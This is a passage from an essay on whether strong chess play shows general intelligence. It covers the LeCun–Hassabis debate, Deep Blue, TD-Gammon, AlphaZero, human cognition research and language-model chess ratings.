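In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this gap to argue that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying that humans "suck" at chess. He attributes this to people lacking the speed and memory to explore the huge tree of possible moves that strong play requires. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans.

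Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the human brain comes close. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, and that Carlsen can play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

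Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues developed the argument in a February 2026 paper. They say Carlsen is good at chess only relative to other people. Chess cannot be very hard, they argue, because it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. It seems hard because evolution shaped human brains for other things, such as moving around and recognising objects, which are much harder for computers. In reply to Hassabis, they say that even if a brain could learn anything computable with unlimited resources, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

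This is a good reply to the part of Hassabis's argument about unlimited resources. With unlimited time and memory, a very simple program could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, so playing well under those conditions does not distinguish an intelligent system from a crude one. But his remark about the invention of chess does not depend on unlimited resources. People with ordinary lifespans invented the game, learned to play it and built machines that play it better than they do, while Stockfish can only play it.

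Someone who loses to a specialist can also still be a generalist. A decathlete may lose to a specialist in all ten events and still be the best all-round athlete on the field. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan) reports a similar objection to LeCun, that people can be generalists without being the best at everything. Chess shows that human ability has limits, as Hassabis accepts, but one game cannot show how wide a range of things people can do.

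It is also hard to justify calling Carlsen "objectively" bad. Nobody has worked out perfect play from the starting position, so Stockfish's rating is relative to other engines, just as Carlsen's is relative to other people. One can compare a player with perfection only in endings with seven or fewer pieces, because computers have calculated the result of every such position.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, comes closer to an absolute standard than a rating does. It consists of 100 positions that each have one best move, as judged by Stockfish. Five experienced players tried about 20 positions each and found the best move in 40% to 75% of them. Players rated 2,400 and 2,035 both scored 75%, while one rated 2,265 scored 50%. With so few puzzles, luck could explain why the higher-rated players didn't always score higher. All five play much better than a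 typical person, yet they all missed at least a quarter of the best moves.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the word "general", but neither thinks people play chess anywhere near perfectly. As with the Atari scores, the proficiency claim needs a stated standard. No human could meet an engine's standard, and whether the standard should be a typical adult, a club player or Carlsen depends on the definition of AGI rather than on facts about chess.

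### From early hopes to Deep Blue

Some pioneers of AI once thought that a strong chess machine would be generally intelligent. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful one would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They expected a good program to need something like human judgement about which moves to consider, because a chess game has far too many possible continuations for any machine to examine them all.

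In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence and moods of its own, and might refuse a game by saying "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." If Hofstadter had been right, beating the world champion would have been excellent evidence of general intelligence.

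IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes Deep Blue's design as a search function combined with an evaluation function, which Alan Turing had proposed in a 1952 paper. The evaluation function gives each position a numerical score. The program searches several moves ahead on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, a rule known as *minimax*.

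For example, suppose the opponent can answer move A by reaching a position worth +3 or −5 to the program, and move B by reaching one worth +1 or 0. Move A offers the best possible outcome, but the opponent would choose −5. Move B guarantees at least 0, so the program plays B. Deep Blue applied this rule to about 200 million positions per second. It was fast enough to examine vast numbers of bad moves, so it did not have to judge which few deserved attention, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a chess program would need to do.

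Davis wrote his review after an earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov won. He already considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone but could not determine whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But he thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out what kind of opponent he faced and exploiting its weaknesses.

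The following year, an improved Deep Blue won 3½–2½. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and said that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who cannot. Amateurs later illustrated his point when they learned to beat the Go program KataGo with rings of stones. However, the 1997 match showed that a machine could beat the best human player without the ability to abstract.

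Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reports that Hofstadter later responded, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He correctly pointed out that the machine shows nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard, but his 1979 prediction was about what a machine would need to win, and it was wrong.

Deep Blue clearly shows that a machine can be strong at chess without being generally intelligent. It is less relevant to RL, because its strength came mainly from fast hardware and from chess knowledge that its engineers and their grandmaster advisers built into it. Someone who holds that performing well in RL environments is sufficient for general intelligence could say that a machine that learned a game from reward would be different.

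### TD-Gammon and the role of the dice

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, developed the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. He explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that board games make good tests because playing them at expert level is very complex, but their inputs and measures of success are clear.

TD-Gammon is a small neural network that looks at a position and estimates how likely each side is to win. To choose a move, the program tries every legal move for the dice it has rolled and picks the one that leads to the position it rates highest. It learned by playing both sides of each game and adjusting its weights w after every move:

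w ← w + α × (V(t+1) − V(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) × ∇V(k),

where the sum runs over all moves k up to t. V(t) is the network's estimate after move t, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇V(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k.

Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and then, one move later, 70%. The earlier estimate was apparently too low, so the formula changes the weights to raise it. It also raises the estimates for the positions before that, but by less. With λ = 0.5, the position one move earlier gets half the correction, and the one before that gets a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so information about who won gradually spreads back from the last moves to the opening.

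Tesauro tested three versions against leading human players:

| Version | Games against itself | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | five leading players | lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | lost 1 point in 40 games |

The three versions lost an average of about 0.25, 0.18 and 0.03 points per game, but the samples are too small to show steady progress. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a cautious guess, the average over 40 games has a standard error of about 0.3, so the three versions could have been equally strong. The results do show that TD-Gammon could play competitively against some of the best players in the world. Experts also changed their minds about some moves because of it. According to *TD Gammon*, an online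 encyclopedia article, the program explored strategies that people had not considered or had wrongly ruled out.

Reward produced only part of this skill. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro reports that a network given only a raw description of the board reached a strong intermediate level. The program needed additional hand-crafted features to come close to the best humans.

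TD-Gammon also succeeded partly because of the game it played. Pollack and Blair noted in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996) that its method had not led to similar breakthroughs in other games. They then trained a backgammon network without RL, using a very simple procedure. They started with a champion network with all weights set to zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play each other. If the copy won, they changed the champion's weights. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998) says that this "worked rather well".

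Their explanation is that backgammon keeps a program that plays against itself from getting stuck. In a game without chance, two copies of a mediocre player may repeat the same kind of game and never discover their mistakes. In backgammon, the dice keep forcing both sides into new positions, and a player who is behind can still recover.

This explains only part of TD-Gammon's success. Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing program played competently but was far weaker than TD-Gammon, which reached master level, so Tesauro's learning method probably mattered too. Still, if backgammon itself makes learning easy, as Pollack and Blair's result suggests, then TD-Gammon's success is weak evidence that the same method would succeed even at chess, and much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

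### AlphaZero's three networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, 2018) showed that one RL method can master several games without hand-crafted features. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then the leading engine, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its search was much more selective, roughly as Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected of a good program. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts its chess strength at about 3,500 Elo and says that experts can understand most of its moves.

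But the researchers trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. They reused only the learning method and the search procedure, which was given each game's rules in advance. The published version couldn't handle dice, so it would have had to be modified before it could learn backgammon. AlphaZero therefore supports Alexander's remark that a good agent would learn whichever board game it met, but only for games without dice whose rules are supplied, and only if a new network is trained for each game.

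Plaat describes the development from Deep Blue to programs like this as progress from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence". That is a fair description of the methods, but each trained program could do only what it had trained for.

AlphaZero also learned chess much less efficiently than people do. It played 44 million training games, about 120 times the 365,000 that a person would play at 20 games a day for 50 years. If an AGI must learn as efficiently as a human, AlphaZero would fail that requirement even at chess, which it plays better than any human.

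### Chess skill and intelligence in people

People are tempted to infer general intelligence from strong chess partly because good chess players seem intelligent. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) tested this impression in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*. They combined the results of 19 studies with about 1,800 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability.

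A correlation of 0.24 means that one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. On an IQ-type scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose chess skill is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score only about 3.6 points above average. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 in young players but 0.11 in adults, and it was lower among players with official rankings. That may partly be because people with little aptitude for chess give up before they earn a ranking, which leaves less variation to measure. Practice probably also matters more as players improve.

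So even among people, chess skill is a poor guide to intelligence. It is also a poor guide to *general* intelligence in the looser sense of being able to do many different things. Every grandmaster can hold a conversation, cook a meal and find the way home, but so can nearly all weaker players. These abilities come with being human and have little to do with chess, so there is no reason to expect them in a machine that plays well.

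Learning chess might still produce other abilities, which would fit the view that reward in one demanding environment leads to broad intelligence. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies of schoolchildren who took chess lessons. On average, the lessons seemed to raise their scores in mathematics, reading and cognitive tests by about a third of a standard deviation. However, hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the improvement might have come from the novelty or the extra attention.

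Sala and Gobet then ran experiments that made this comparison. In the larger one, with 233 children, some learned chess, some learned checkers and the rest had their normal lessons. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. The chess course lasted only about 25 hours, so years of serious study might have some effect. But if a child's brain, which already connects many abilities, gets so little general benefit from chess, there is little reason to expect a network trained only on chess to get more.

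### Language models at the chessboard

For most of the history of AI, the strong chess programs were narrow and there were no broad systems to compare them with. Language models have made the comparison possible. chessbenchllm rates them by their results against one another and against programs with known ratings on Lichess, a website where people play chess. It also converts some of these ratings into rough estimates on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Its ratings in November 2026 included:

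| Player | Lichess rating | 95% interval | FIDE estimate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 2132 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 1763 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 1652 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545–1741 | | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | | 23 |
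| Random legal moves | 400 | | | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 378 | 258–498 | | 38 |

Gemini 4 Carbon plays like a strong club player and would beat the great majority of people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 play like ordinary club players. All three are good at chess compared with the median person, but not compared with Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 750 points above Gemini's estimate. The gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is about the same size, as far as the scales can be compared. Eubos, a modest engine that chessbenchllm uses as a fixed point for its ratings, has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other.

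Some of these figures are very uncertain because the models have played few games. According to chessbenchllm, the models would probably also do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting an opponent's habitual mistakes.

The ratings nevertheless show that a more broadly capable model can be worse at chess. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, can write software and answer questions in dozens of fields, but its chess rating is about the same as that of a program that moves at random. Part of the reason is probably that it forfeits games by making illegal moves, which the random program never does. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a much less capable model from 2023, is rated over 1,200 points higher. It answers without reasoning first, so its strength probably comes from the many records of chess games in its training text.

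Chess strength is related to breadth, since nearly all the models at the top of the table are recent. Epoch AI uses its chess puzzles because they plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning, although it thinks chess has little wider significance. When it published the puzzles in December 2025, no leading model had solved as many as 40% of them. A model that plays chess well without being designed for it has shown *some* general ability, which Deep Blue never did. But a developer could produce the same rating by adding millions of chess games to the training data, without improving the model at anything else.

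General models also make mistakes that a chess engine would not. According to The AI Corner, Hassabis has described how a model may consider a move, identify it as a blunder, fail to find a better one and play it anyway. An engine that searches systematically always plays the highest-valued move it has found, even when every move it has examined looks bad.

Developers can also give a language model specialist skill by building a specialist system into it. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen has a rating of 2,697, which is grandmaster level. Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which reads the position and has a rating of 2,987 when it plays alone. Without that network, the language model's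 rating dropped to 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. It could still write sentences about chess, but the network had supplied nearly all its playing skill.

A general model with access to a computer does not need a built-in chess engine, because it could download Stockfish and copy its moves. The model will beat Carlsen if the rules of a test allow this, but may lose to a good club player if they do not, even though its general abilities are the same in both cases.
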